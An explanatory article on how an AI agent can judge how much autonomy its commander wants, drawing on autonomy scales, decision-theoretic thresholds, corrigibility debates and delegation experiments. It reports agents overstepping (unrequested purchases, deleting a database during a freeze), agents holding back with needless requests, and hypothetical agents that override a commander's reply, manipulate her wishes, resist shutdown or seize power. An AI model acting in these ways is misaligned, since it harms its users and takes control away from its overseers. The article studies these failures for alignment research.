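# How an AI agent can ask its commander how much autonomy to take

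## What the agent has to find out

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task for a person by taking actions such as reading files, sending messages, running code and spending money. The person whose instructions it carries out is its commander, who could be an army officer, a customer or a software developer. Commanders often keep their instructions short. Suppose a manager tells an agent with access to her email and the company's files to "sort out the supplier contracts before Friday". The agent could only summarise the contracts, with prices and end dates. It could draft renewals for her to approve. Or it could send the renewals itself, in the company's name, and tell her on Friday that the job is done.

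An instruction is underspecified when it omits something the agent needs in order to act as the commander wants. The manager's instruction omits two such things. She hasn't said what result she wants, since "sort out" could mean renew, renegotiate, cancel the duplicates or just put the paperwork in order. This is called task ambiguity. She also hasn't said how much the agent may decide alone. Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without involving the commander, and desired autonomy is the amount the commander wants it to take on this particular task. The manager knows that amount, or would if someone asked her, but the agent has only an estimate.

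The agent may know what result the manager wants but not how much autonomy she is giving it, or the reverse. If she writes "renew all eleven contracts on last year's terms", the result is plain, but the agent still can't tell whether she expects to read the letters before they go. If she writes "do whatever you think best with the contracts, I don't need to see it", she has settled the autonomy but said almost nothing about the result. The agent may therefore learn nothing about its autonomy from a good question about the task. Asking "One year or three?" helps it write a better draft, but it still won't know whether to send the letters without her approval. Much of the research on agents that ask questions concerns the task, so the distinction matters when reading it.

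People seem to be vaguer about the authority they give an agent than about the results they want. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe that in long workflows the allocation of authority is "often much less explicit than the requested outcome". They point out that a user may authorise an agent to gather information and still expect to make the consequential decisions. They also note that authority can differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. A manager may therefore want the agent to have different levels of autonomy for different parts of a job, such as freedom to read any contract but not to sign one.

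Unclear goals and unclear constraints also cause different failures. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 computer tasks, each in seven versions: one with full information, and six with the goal, context, or constraints blurred or removed. The constraints were permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and things the agent must preserve. The study tested five language models in four harnesses (the software around a model that manages its context and tools). With full information, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. Unclear goals cut completion by 57 percentage points, but most runs still kept to the constraints. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2 points but compliance by 73. When the constraints were missing, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, but none of those runs met the constraints.

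The graders held agents to rules that nobody had told them, so the drop doesn't measure disobedience, and a rule about which files to open is not quite the same as desired autonomy. But the pattern carries over to the contracts. The manager will notice if an agent can't work out the goal, because it tends to leave work unfinished. If it misjudges its limits, it tends to finish the work, so she may not notice the mistake until she hears from a supplier whose contract it renewed.

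### Intentions, desires and abilities

A clarifying question is one whose answer from the commander could change what the agent does or how much it does alone. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework from Meta, similarly recommends that the agent clarify goal, context and constraints "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". Three kinds of question qualify.

Questions about intentions concern the purpose of the task and the end state that the commander has in mind. One example is "What happens on Friday?" If the auditors come on Friday, a tidy summary may be enough. If the contracts lapse on Friday, someone has to send renewals by then, and even a perfect draft is a failure if it sits unread over the weekend. The answer also affects the agent's estimate of how much autonomy to take, because a hard deadline makes it more likely that the manager would rather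 have the agent act than wait for her. But she may care a great deal about the lapse and still insist on signing everything herself.

The agent asks about desires to learn the commander's preferences. Some are about the task, such as whether she wants the cheapest supplier or the one that delivers on time. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries to fix a software bug without understanding that the fix must also work with older versions of the program. Other preferences are about the commander's own involvement, and the agent can ask directly how much autonomy she wants it to have: "Do you want to see every renewal before it goes out, or only the ones that cost more than last year?"

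"Abilities" has two senses, which call for different questions. One is the commander's ability to answer correctly, to be reached by the agent, and to take over the task. To find out about these, the agent might ask "Are you reachable on Thursday afternoon?" or "Do you know which of these two price lists is current?" Mirsky and colleagues warn that passing a decision up to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. A manager who inherited the contracts last week can approve a renewal, but her approval adds little protection.

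The other sense is what the commander believes the agent can do, because her wording depends on it. If she thinks the agent can only write drafts, then "sort out" didn't include sending letters, however broad the phrase is. If she wrongly thinks it can judge whether a price is competitive, she may hand over a decision that she would take back if she knew it couldn't. Bansal and colleagues describe this second danger, in which a user who doesn't properly understand an agent's limits may over-rely on it and give it work it cannot complete. Users can also be wrong about what an agent can access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. An agent can address such misunderstandings by stating what it can and can't do and asking whether that changes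 the instruction: "I can send these from your account, but I can't check the prices against the market. Does that change what you want me to do?"

The agent doesn't have to ask about all of this. D'Oro and colleagues want agents to learn a user's changing preferences and abilities, and they treat personalisation as the ability to resolve an ambiguity without asking. But past behaviour is weaker evidence about autonomy than it looks. If the manager approved the last twenty renewals without changing a word, she may trust the agent's drafts, or she may have stopped reading them.

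### Five roles for the commander

To estimate how much autonomy the commander wants, the agent needs a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a suitable one because it defines each level by the user's remaining role. The paper works through one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at five levels, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. Here is the contracts job at each of those levels.

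| Level | Role of the commander | How the contracts job goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans the work and goes through the contracts herself. The agent summarises a clause or suggests wording when she calls on it. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the list. She deals with two difficult suppliers, the agent drafts the rest, and she can edit or take over any draft. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and drafts everything and asks her along the way which suppliers and terms she prefers. She requests changes and does not make them herself. |
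| 4 | Approver | The agent settles the terms and comes to her only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance before sending. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent renews and sends. She can read the log and shut the agent down, and has no other control. |

The consultant and approver levels are easy to confuse because in both the agent sends the commander a message and waits. Feng and colleagues distinguish them by the content of the message. In their example, an agent at the approver level has already picked a format for the report and asks for a yes or no, while an agent at the consultant level may ask the user what the report should be like. For the contracts, an agent at the approver level might write, "I've drafted one-year renewals, shall I send them?", while one at the consultant level might write, "What matters to you in these renewals?"

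If the manager's message means she wants drafts to approve, she is an approver, and if it means the agent should send the renewals without asking, she is an observer. If she wants a summary, her role depends on what it is for. She is the operator if the summary is a first step, after which she decides what to do about each supplier. If the summary is all she wants, an agent that writes it without contacting her treats her as an observer of a small and harmless job. The level of autonomy depends on the task, so an agent can't fully estimate how much autonomy she wants while the task is unclear. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it can have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

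Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and they can let a less capable one run alone on a narrow job. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) offers some experimental support. It reports that one model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs inside its maker's own harness but in only 10.5% inside another, OpenCode, where it tended to stop without asking and leave only a trial run behind. Since the model was the same, the difference came from the software around it. Capability still matters to the commander. The manager, for example, has good reason to want less autonomy for an agent that misreads contracts.

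But a developer chooses a level for many users and tasks, whereas desired autonomy is specific to one commander and one task. The scale provides names for the possible answers, but the agent still has to find out which one this manager would give, and Feng and colleagues list "When should an agent consult the user?" among their open questions. The manager's answer can also change before Friday. Adjustable autonomy is a design in which control of a decision can move between human and agent during the task, so the manager could start as a collaborator on Tuesday and become an observer when she boards a plane on Thursday.

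### Overstepping and holding back

An agent can misjudge how much autonomy its commander wants in two ways. It can overstep by taking more than the commander wants, or hold back by asking or waiting when the commander wants the work done.

In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card without being asked to buy anything. Of the 695 publicly reported incidents in the collection, they classed 261 as boundary violations, in which the agent reached further or did more than the user had asked. These figures don't show how often agents overstep, because the collection includes only reported failures. The category is also wider than autonomy, and includes a photo editor that lightened a student's skin when she wanted a more professional headshot. A clarifying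 question would not have prevented another incident, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database even though he had already ordered a freeze on all changes.

An agent can exceed its authority even when the outcome is good. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a woman who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. It gives her the list, and also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing she needed, but the agent has made a decision that she had kept for herself. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, therefore scores completion and authorisation separately. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers built the tasks from 44 known cases of overstepping, so their conclusion that a user can expect an agent to exceed its authority in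 one of every five delegated tasks seems too strong. Across 24 combinations of model, settings and harness, they found no correlation between finishing tasks and staying within bounds, so a manager can't infer from an agent's good work that it will stop where she would want it to.

Holding back too much gets less attention than overstepping, perhaps because it produces no incident to report. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that kept requesting detailed instructions from their human operators, even where an operator had told the agent to act autonomously, though technical faults may explain part of this. Each request has an interruption cost, meaning the time and effort it takes from the commander and the concentration it breaks. Many users do not want to sit and watch an agent work, as *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes. Mirsky and colleagues illustrate both errors with an assistant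 that organises someone's busy week. It can probably move a routine appointment without asking, but it should not cancel an important meeting, and it stops being useful if it seeks confirmation for everything. Waiting can also do harm. If the contracts lapse before the commander answers the agent's question, the company has no supplier.

How an agent weighs two errors affects what it does with a vague instruction. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) call these errors omission, leaving out something the request needed, and commission, doing something it did not need. If omission is *r* times as bad as commission, the agent should take any step whose probability of being needed exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). At *r* = 9 that threshold is one in ten, so the agent will do a lot that nobody asked for. They offer this as an interpretation of agents' behaviour and do not claim to have found the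 mechanism. To test one consequence, they worded the same requests precisely, moderately and vaguely, keeping the minimum set of tools needed the same. Seven models kept almost exactly to that minimum on precise requests but used about 2.7 times as many tools on vague ones. For example, a banking agent asked for a balance might also retrieve the transaction history.

Human judges reviewed 340 of these extra steps and called 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. They wanted none of the extra steps taken on precise requests and 15.6% of those taken on vague ones. The literal wording of a request is therefore a decent but incomplete guide to what people want. These steps only retrieved private data, and people would presumably be less tolerant of an agent signing a contract they hadn't asked for.

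One could set a default for each type of action. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that agents should leave agreements and commitments to their human user and work without step-by-step intervention inside a mandate that the user has approved. With the contracts, the agent would read, compare and draft freely, but leave sending the renewals to the manager. This is a sensible starting estimate because sending a renewal may bind the company, unlike drafting one. It leaves open whether "sort out" was already such a mandate. An agent that can ask has a third option besides acting and leaving the step undone. Whether it should ask depends on the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without one, before accounting for the drawbacks of asking.

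### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of research bear on how an agent should make this estimate, each with different strengths. With decision models, researchers can calculate when the benefits of asking a question outweigh the drawbacks, using probabilities and weights that they supply. Military practice draws on experience with human subordinates, who learn to act on a superior's intent within limits and to give a back-brief, restating the order and their plan, before they move. Experiments with people and robots record real reactions, often on small tasks. Tests of language-model agents provide the most data, though the answers often come from a simulated user. Records from deployed agents cover real commanders and real work, but a manager who lets an agent run for an hour may have wanted that or may have forgotten about it. In surveys, researchers can ask people directly how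 much autonomy they would give, but respondents usually have no real work at stake when they answer.

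## Decision models: act, ask, or prepare and wait

In decision theory, an agent chooses between acting and asking by calculating the expected utility of each option. It gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome would be for the commander. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the highest total.

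*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a decision model for LookOut, an assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing until the user clicked its icon, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or, without asking, open the calendar and fill in an appointment with the date and time it had found in the email.

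### Horvitz's thresholds

Without the option of asking, there are four possible outcomes, because LookOut either acts or does nothing and the user either wants the service or doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(do nothing) = *p* × u(do nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(do nothing, unwanted)

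Plotted against *p*, these are two straight lines, and they cross at a threshold. LookOut should act if *p* is above the threshold and do nothing if it is below. Setting the two equations equal gives its position:

threshold = loss from acting wrongly ÷ (loss from acting wrongly + loss from wrongly doing nothing)

Each loss is the difference in utility between the two options in that situation, so the threshold changes with the user's circumstances. When the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying, so LookOut needs stronger evidence that the user wants one before opening it. The threshold is lower on a larger screen, where the window covers less of what the user is looking at, and when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse for them.

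Asking adds a third line to the graph. Horvitz observes that an unnecessary question usually bothers users less than an unnecessary action, but that users who want the service usually prefer to get it without being asked. So the line for asking is usually highest somewhere in the middle, which produces two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

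Suppose, for illustration, that the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1 and the wrong choice is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants, because the user gets the right result but has to answer a question. LookOut should then ask whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the user is concentrating so hard that the interruption lowers the value of asking to 0.5, both thresholds become 0.5. If it falls any lower, asking is never the best option, however unsure LookOut is.

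LookOut estimates the probability that the user wants an appointment, and the thresholds reflect how much autonomy the user wants it to take. Horvitz provided default utilities, but users could enter their own or skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly. A user who sets the upper threshold at 0.99 wants LookOut to act alone only when it is almost certain. A user who sets both at 0.3 never wants to be asked and will accept many wrong guesses.

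In this model, asking has one fixed utility if the user wants the service and another if the user doesn't. The agent can use these utilities to decide whether to ask, but not to compare two questions or allow for a misleading reply. To do either of those, it has to calculate what an answer is worth.

### What an answer is worth

To calculate the value of information, the agent goes through the replies it might receive. For each one it works out what it would then do and how well it would expect that to turn out, and it weights the result by the probability of the reply. Then it subtracts the expected utility of the best thing it could do without asking:

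value of information = Σ P(*z*) × max EU(*a* | *z*) − max EU(*a*)

The sum is over the possible replies *z*, and each maximum is over the actions *a* open to the agent. The agent should ask if the result is larger than the interruption cost. The result is never negative, since the agent can ignore a reply, and it is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the commander said.

Suppose the agent whose manager told it to "sort out the supplier contracts before Friday" knows that she wants them renewed. It doesn't know whether she wants it to finish the job alone or wants to approve the letters first. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the first possibility and 0.3 to the second. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

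| | She wants it finished (0.7) | She wants to approve first (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the renewals alone | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Draft them and wait | 6 | 8 | 6.6 |

The agent shouldn't send the letters, even though she probably wants it to. Sending them when she wanted to approve them first is 28 points worse than waiting, while waiting when she wanted the job finished is only 4 points worse than sending. Horvitz's formula puts the threshold at 28/(28 + 4), so sending is the better choice only if the agent is more than 87.5% sure that she wants the job finished. The rule in *OverAct*, by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, gives the same threshold. Leaving out a wanted step is one seventh as bad here as taking an unwanted one, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 1/7), or 0.875.

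Suppose the agent can ask her and get a perfectly reliable answer. It would send the letters if she wanted the job finished and wait if she didn't, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Without asking, its best option had an expected value of 6.6, so the answer is worth 2.8.

A question is most valuable at the threshold probability of 0.875, where sending and waiting have the same expected value. A perfect answer is worth 3.5 there, but only 2 at a probability of 0.5, because the agent would wait anyway and waiting is fairly harmless. Above the threshold the value drops steeply, to 1.4 at 0.95. An agent that is 88% sure what its commander wants can therefore have more reason to ask than one at even odds.

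### When the reply may mislead

People don't always answer carefully. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I take care of these?" A manager who wants the work finished says "just handle it" with probability 0.9. A manager who wants to approve the letters first says it with probability 0.2, perhaps because she takes "handle" to mean preparing them for her. Otherwise, either manager says "let me see them first".

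Before asking, the agent can work out how each reply would change its estimate. The probability that the manager wants the job finished and says "just handle it" is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The probability that she wants to approve it but gives the same reply is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability that she wants the job finished is therefore 0.63 ÷ 0.69, or 0.913, after that reply and 0.07 ÷ 0.31, or 0.226, after the other.

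| Reply | Probability of hearing it | New estimate that she wants it finished | Best action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Just handle it" | 0.69 | 0.913 | Send | 7.39 |
| "Let me see them first" | 0.31 | 0.226 | Draft and wait | 7.55 |

Weighting the two expected values by their probabilities gives 7.44, which is only 0.84 better than not asking. Most of the drop in the benefit of asking, from 2.8 to 0.84, comes from the 6% of cases in which she says "just handle it" but wanted to see the letters, because the agent loses 28 points in each. If an interruption subtracts 1 point, the agent should ask a manager who answers reliably, but not this one.

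Slightly more careless replies would make the question worthless. If a manager who wants to approve says "just handle it" with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the estimate after that reply is exactly 0.875, and the agent gains nothing by acting on it. The wording of the question therefore matters. "Do you want to read the letters before they go out?" is harder to answer wrongly than "Shall I take care of these?" and takes the manager about the same effort.

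A question only about the task, such as "One year or three?", leaves the estimate at 0.7, so it doesn't help the agent choose between sending and waiting.

### A draft as the middle option

By drafting the letters and waiting, the agent expects 6.6 of the 9.4 points it could get with a perfect answer, without asking anything. Suppose it couldn't draft the letters and could only send them or do nothing, which is worth 0 whatever she wants. Without asking, its best option would then be to send them on a 70% guess, for an expected value of 1. A perfect answer would be worth 6 points instead of 2.8, and the unreliable one 4.1 instead of 0.84. The unreliable answer would then be worth the 1 point lost by interrupting her, which it wasn't when the agent could draft.

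A perfect answer from the manager is worth exactly what the agent expects to lose by not having it. Drafting the letters without sending them keeps that loss small, because a draft doesn't commit the company to anything. If the manager wanted to approve the letters, the agent has done the right thing, and if she wanted them sent, the result is a short delay and some reading for her.

One of Horvitz's design principles is to prefer "doing less" but getting it right. When LookOut couldn't find an exact time in a message, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Users could also restrict it to putting a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. Even at its most autonomous setting, LookOut only drafted the appointment and left the user to correct and save it. A patent that Horvitz filed in April 1999 lists "suggested action with user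 approval" as an alternative to automatic action.

A draft still interrupts the manager eventually, because she has to read the letters, and the values of 6 and 8 have to account for that effort. A draft is in a sense a question asked after the work is done, and her approval both answers it and lets the agent finish.

Waiting can also be risky. Suppose the agent asks "What happens on Friday?" and learns that the contracts lapse then. If the risk that she won't read the drafts in time takes 8 points off waiting in both columns, waiting is now worth −1.4. Sending is still worth 1, so it is now better than waiting. The threshold for sending has fallen from 0.875 to 0.625. The agent is no surer than before that she wants it to act alone, but her answer about the purpose of the task has changed what it should do. Asking her directly whether she wants to approve the letters is also much more worthwhile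 than before.

### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic is only as good as its inputs, such as the 0.7 and the −20, and decision theory doesn't supply them. For LookOut, Horvitz got the probabilities from a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording. He first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then continued to learn from the user's behavior. If the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading a message, LookOut labeled that message as relevant.

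This works because people who want their calendar open it, so their actions show what they wanted. There is much less evidence of whether a manager wanted to approve a letter. If the agent sends the renewals and she says nothing, she may be satisfied, or she may not have noticed.

The utilities are harder still to justify. LookOut used either default utilities or ones the user entered. Horvitz points out that users who set a threshold directly imply a set of utilities, but they may not have thought those utilities through. His paper describes studies of how long people read a message before they want help with it, but it reports no trial of whether people were better off with his thresholds than with a simpler rule. Researchers have since tested a value-of-information rule on language-model agents, but an agent can't learn from such tests how much a wrongly sent renewal would harm this particular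 manager.

An agent can at least check which of its guesses affect the decision. In the contracts example, raising the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 reverses the decision, since sending is then worth 7 and waiting 6.2. The exact value of sending the letters against her wishes, set at −20, matters less. At a probability of 0.7, waiting is better as long as that value is below about −1.3, so the agent only needs to know that the mistake would be more than trivial.

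Overconfidence is more dangerous because it affects both the decision to act and the decision to ask. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the manager wants the letters sent, but the evidence only justifies 80%. The agent will send them, expecting 9.7 points, when at 80% the expected value is 4 points for sending and 6.4 for waiting. It will also value a perfect answer at only 0.28 points, so it won't ask, even though at 80% the answer is worth 3.2.

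### Checking as a standing goal

One response is to have the agent check with its commander routinely, not only when its own estimates favour checking. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), has proposed this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a future system that pursues goals, reflects on itself and keeps learning on its own. In a comment on his post *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, he says the agent should infer what the commander means, then check with the commander if the predicted consequences exceed a threshold the commander has set, or if it has conflicting readings of the instruction. The agent may learn about the commander's intentions over time, but Herd would not let it relax its criteria for checking consequential plans much. He calls this goal "do what I mean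 and check" in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024).

Unlike a value-of-information calculation, Herd's rule makes the agent check whenever the consequences are large, even if it is almost sure of the answer. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the manager wants the letters sent, and asking loses 2 points. A perfect answer is worth 1.4 points, so by the value-of-information calculation, the agent should send them without asking. Under Herd's rule, if the manager has set the threshold so that anything binding the company exceeds it, the agent asks anyway and loses 0.6 points on average. But if the agent is overconfident and the true probability is 80%, asking is 3.6 points better than sending. The rule therefore protects against bad estimates, but only partly, because the agent still has to predict the consequences and won't check a step that it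 wrongly believes is minor.

Herd's model for all this is a good employee. When asked to prepare some reports for the first time, this employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. When told to set up a European division, they consult the boss before committing the budget to a plan, even if they are sure it would work, because each plan would open up some opportunities and close off others. They also ask before arranging a month's holiday for the boss, even if they are quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants one.

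The holiday example separates questions about the task from questions about autonomy. The employee knows what result the boss would like, so asking about that would be worth almost nothing. The employee asks because the boss will probably dislike having the decision made for them. A calculation can include this by giving a low utility to a good outcome that the boss didn't get to choose. The contracts table does this, since the −20 applies even if every letter is perfect. The danger is that a designer leaves it out and scores the agent only on results.

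Herd has several other reasons for preferring this goal to the more ambitious one of giving an AGI human values. Nobody has to define those values precisely before switching the system on, and people can change their minds as they go. Following instructions includes stopping when told to. The people in charge can also ask the agent how it would interpret various commands, and correct it before it becomes more capable, so a design that starts out only roughly right can improve. Herd expects developers to try something like this anyway, because it leaves them in control. He isn't sure it would turn out well, and says pausing development would probably be wiser. He worries, among other things, that an agent might take "follow instructions" to an extreme and seize power so that nothing could stop it from carrying out its instructions.

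Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is dangerous to give an agent the goal of doing what its commander wants. In Harms's view, such an agent treats the commander's words as evidence of their wishes, like an entry in their diary. If it can infer those wishes well enough from other evidence, it may become confident that it knows better than the commander. If then ordered to shut down, it won't obey, because shutting down is a bad way to give the commander what it believes they want.

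The contracts example shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent has studied the manager long enough to be 99.9% sure that she wants the letters sent. It asks anyway, and she says, "Let me see them first." In the example, a manager who wants the work finished gives that reply one time in ten, so the agent's estimate falls only to 99.2%, far above the threshold of 87.5%, and it sends the letters. If its starting estimate is above about 98.2%, none of her replies can stop it. An agent with a better model of people would know that someone who wants letters sent hardly ever asks to see them first, so it would give the reply much more weight, but it would still decide for itself whether to believe her.

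Harms also warns that an agent whose goal is to help people get what they want might manipulate them into wanting things that are easier to provide. In a mild version, the agent asks the manager, "You don't need to see these, do you?" because it expects her to say no.

Herd's 2024 post contains part of an answer. It describes an agent whose goal is to do what you say, and which learns what you tend to mean by your words rather than what you want. When Harms objected, Herd accepted that he would be happy with an agent that did what he wanted instead of what he said, provided that it understood "wanted" in exactly the right sense. But he thought that sense would be so hard to convey that he would rather have an agent that guesses as little as possible. In the contracts example, such an agent would take "let me see them first" to rule out sending the contracts and would choose from the remaining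 options, rather than weigh the instruction as evidence against its own estimate.

The two proposals often lead to the same behaviour. Harms imagines an agent that Alice has sent to buy groceries. A sale leaves the agent with spare money, and it has good reason to think she would like some ice cream. He accepts that an agent built on either his proposal or Herd's would not buy it, whereas one that pursued everything Alice wants would. But he considers "do what I mean" underspecified, because it doesn't settle what the agent should do with its spare time and resources while it carries out an instruction. A reply defending Herd's proposal granted that the proposal doesn't specify how strongly the agent should dislike getting things wrong, and added that Harms's may have the same gap. In the contracts example that dislike is the −20, so someone still has to supply the number even if the agent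 has a standing goal of checking.

Harms's alternative is to train an agent to have corrigibility as its only goal. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said a corrigible agent obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways, reports what might be going wrong, and keeps those people in control. He excludes all other goals because any of them would give the agent a reason to resist correction. He still calls the plan extremely dangerous and says essentially nobody has tested it.

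Herd has since moved some way towards Harms's view. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he writes that the approach is harder than he first thought and that Harms's target is probably better, although he doubts that developers will adopt it. The main problem is that an agent whose goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that instruction. Herd considers making the next instruction the goal instead, but that gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, after which it couldn't receive one. His best suggestion, which he admits feels like a "clumsy hack", is a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the current one.

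Any rule that has the agent check with its commander also works only if the commander pays attention to the checks. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an article about how far an AI system should act on its own model of what people mean, describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the system is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and its user no longer watches for mistakes. A manager who has stopped reading the agent's drafts says "just handle it" whether or not she would have wanted to change the letter, so the agent learns nothing from her reply.

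## Models of the commander's abilities: accuracy, delay and attention

How much a question helps an agent depends on the commander's ability to answer it. The manager may not know which renewal is best for the company. Even if she knows, she may be on a plane when the question arrives, or have questions from nine other agents to answer. The value-of-information calculation in the contracts example included the chance of a careless reply, but not the effects of a late reply or of keeping another agent waiting. Researchers have modelled these limits separately.

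### Orders that may be mistaken

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how far a robot, meaning any autonomous system, should follow a person who sometimes gives the wrong order. The person and the robot have the same goal, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which might be price and punctuality when the action is choosing a supplier. The robot has to infer the weights from the orders it receives, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

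The person makes mistakes, but makes expensive ones less often than cheap ones:

P(order *a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* ÷ β)

The rationality parameter β measures how erratic the person is. When it is close to 0, the person nearly always gives the best order, and when it is very large, the orders are random. Suppose renewing with one supplier is worth 10 to the manager and renewing with another is worth 8. She orders the better renewal 98% of the time if β is 0.5, 73% of the time if it is 2, and 55% of the time if it is 10.

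Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the person's order. They define the autonomy advantage as the expected value of what the robot does minus the expected value of what the person ordered. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so it can never do better than the person's orders.

Always obeying is the best policy for a robot only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, a robot that learns from the whole history of orders can do better by sometimes disobeying, because it can weigh one odd order against many sensible ones. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. The more erratic the person was, the more the robot could eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it took to learn, because erratic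 orders are poor evidence of what someone wants.

These results assume that the agent has the right model of the person, and disobedience is dangerous when it doesn't. Suppose three suppliers charge $10,000, $12,000 and $14,000 for the same service, and the manager orders the agent to renew with the middle one because it always delivers on time. The agent's model of her preferences includes only price, so the best choice can be the cheapest supplier or the most expensive one, depending on whether she likes low or high prices, but never the middle one. The agent therefore treats her order as a mistake, however often she repeats it.

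In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Giving an agent too many possible reasons for an order is therefore safer than giving it too few.

Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes can also mislead the robot, depending on how it learns. The best method in theory averages over all the weights the person might have, and a wrong value of β can change the robot's decisions. A simpler method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. With this method, the robot chooses the same actions whatever value of β it assumes. It also follows the person's first order if some set of weights would make that order the best one.

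Milli and colleagues turn this property into a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed that order if it had come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

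Unlike their robot, an agent that can ask questions has a more direct test. When an order makes no sense to it, it can ask the manager, "Why this supplier?" If she answers, "They deliver on time", the agent immediately learns which feature it was missing.

The autonomy advantage measures only the value of the results, not how much autonomy anyone wants. A manager who would rather make her own mistakes therefore gains nothing in this model from having her orders followed. Herd's employee, who asks before booking the boss's holiday, would score badly on it. Harms's objection to agents that infer their commander's wishes applies to this robot too. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but say that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

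### Do commanders know what they know?

An agent could ask the commander whether she knows the answer, but that works only if she can tell whether she does. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this ability, which they call metaknowledge, by having people share work with an AI system.

In the working paper behind the article, Fügener and colleagues asked online workers to label 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible labels for each. The AI was an image classifier slightly better at the task than the average person. Some workers labelled every image themselves. Others knew the classifier's overall accuracy and could pass it any image. They were paid for each correct label, whether it came from them or the classifier. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the classifier kept the images it was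 confident about and passed the rest to a person.

| Who labelled the images | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
| People, who could pass images to the classifier | 74.0% |
| Classifier, which passed uncertain images to people | 87.0% |

The classifier gave each of its answers a probability of being right, and it passed an image to its human partner when that probability was below 71.7%, the accuracy of the average person. The rule worked because the probabilities were realistic, averaging 76.9% when 77 of the 100 answers were right. Even weak partners helped, and the classifier did worse with a person than alone in only three of 146 pairings.

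People gained much less from passing images on, and the difference between 71.7% and 74.0% was not statistically significant. Reluctance to use the classifier doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, the researchers advised some workers to pass on every image they weren't certain about. The share they passed on rose from 13% to 34%, but their accuracy reached only 76.7%, no better than leaving everything to the classifier. The workers acted consistently on how certain they felt, but among the images that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, they felt no less certain about the harder ones. In a later experiment, telling workers the correct answer after each image made no measurable difference to how well they delegated.

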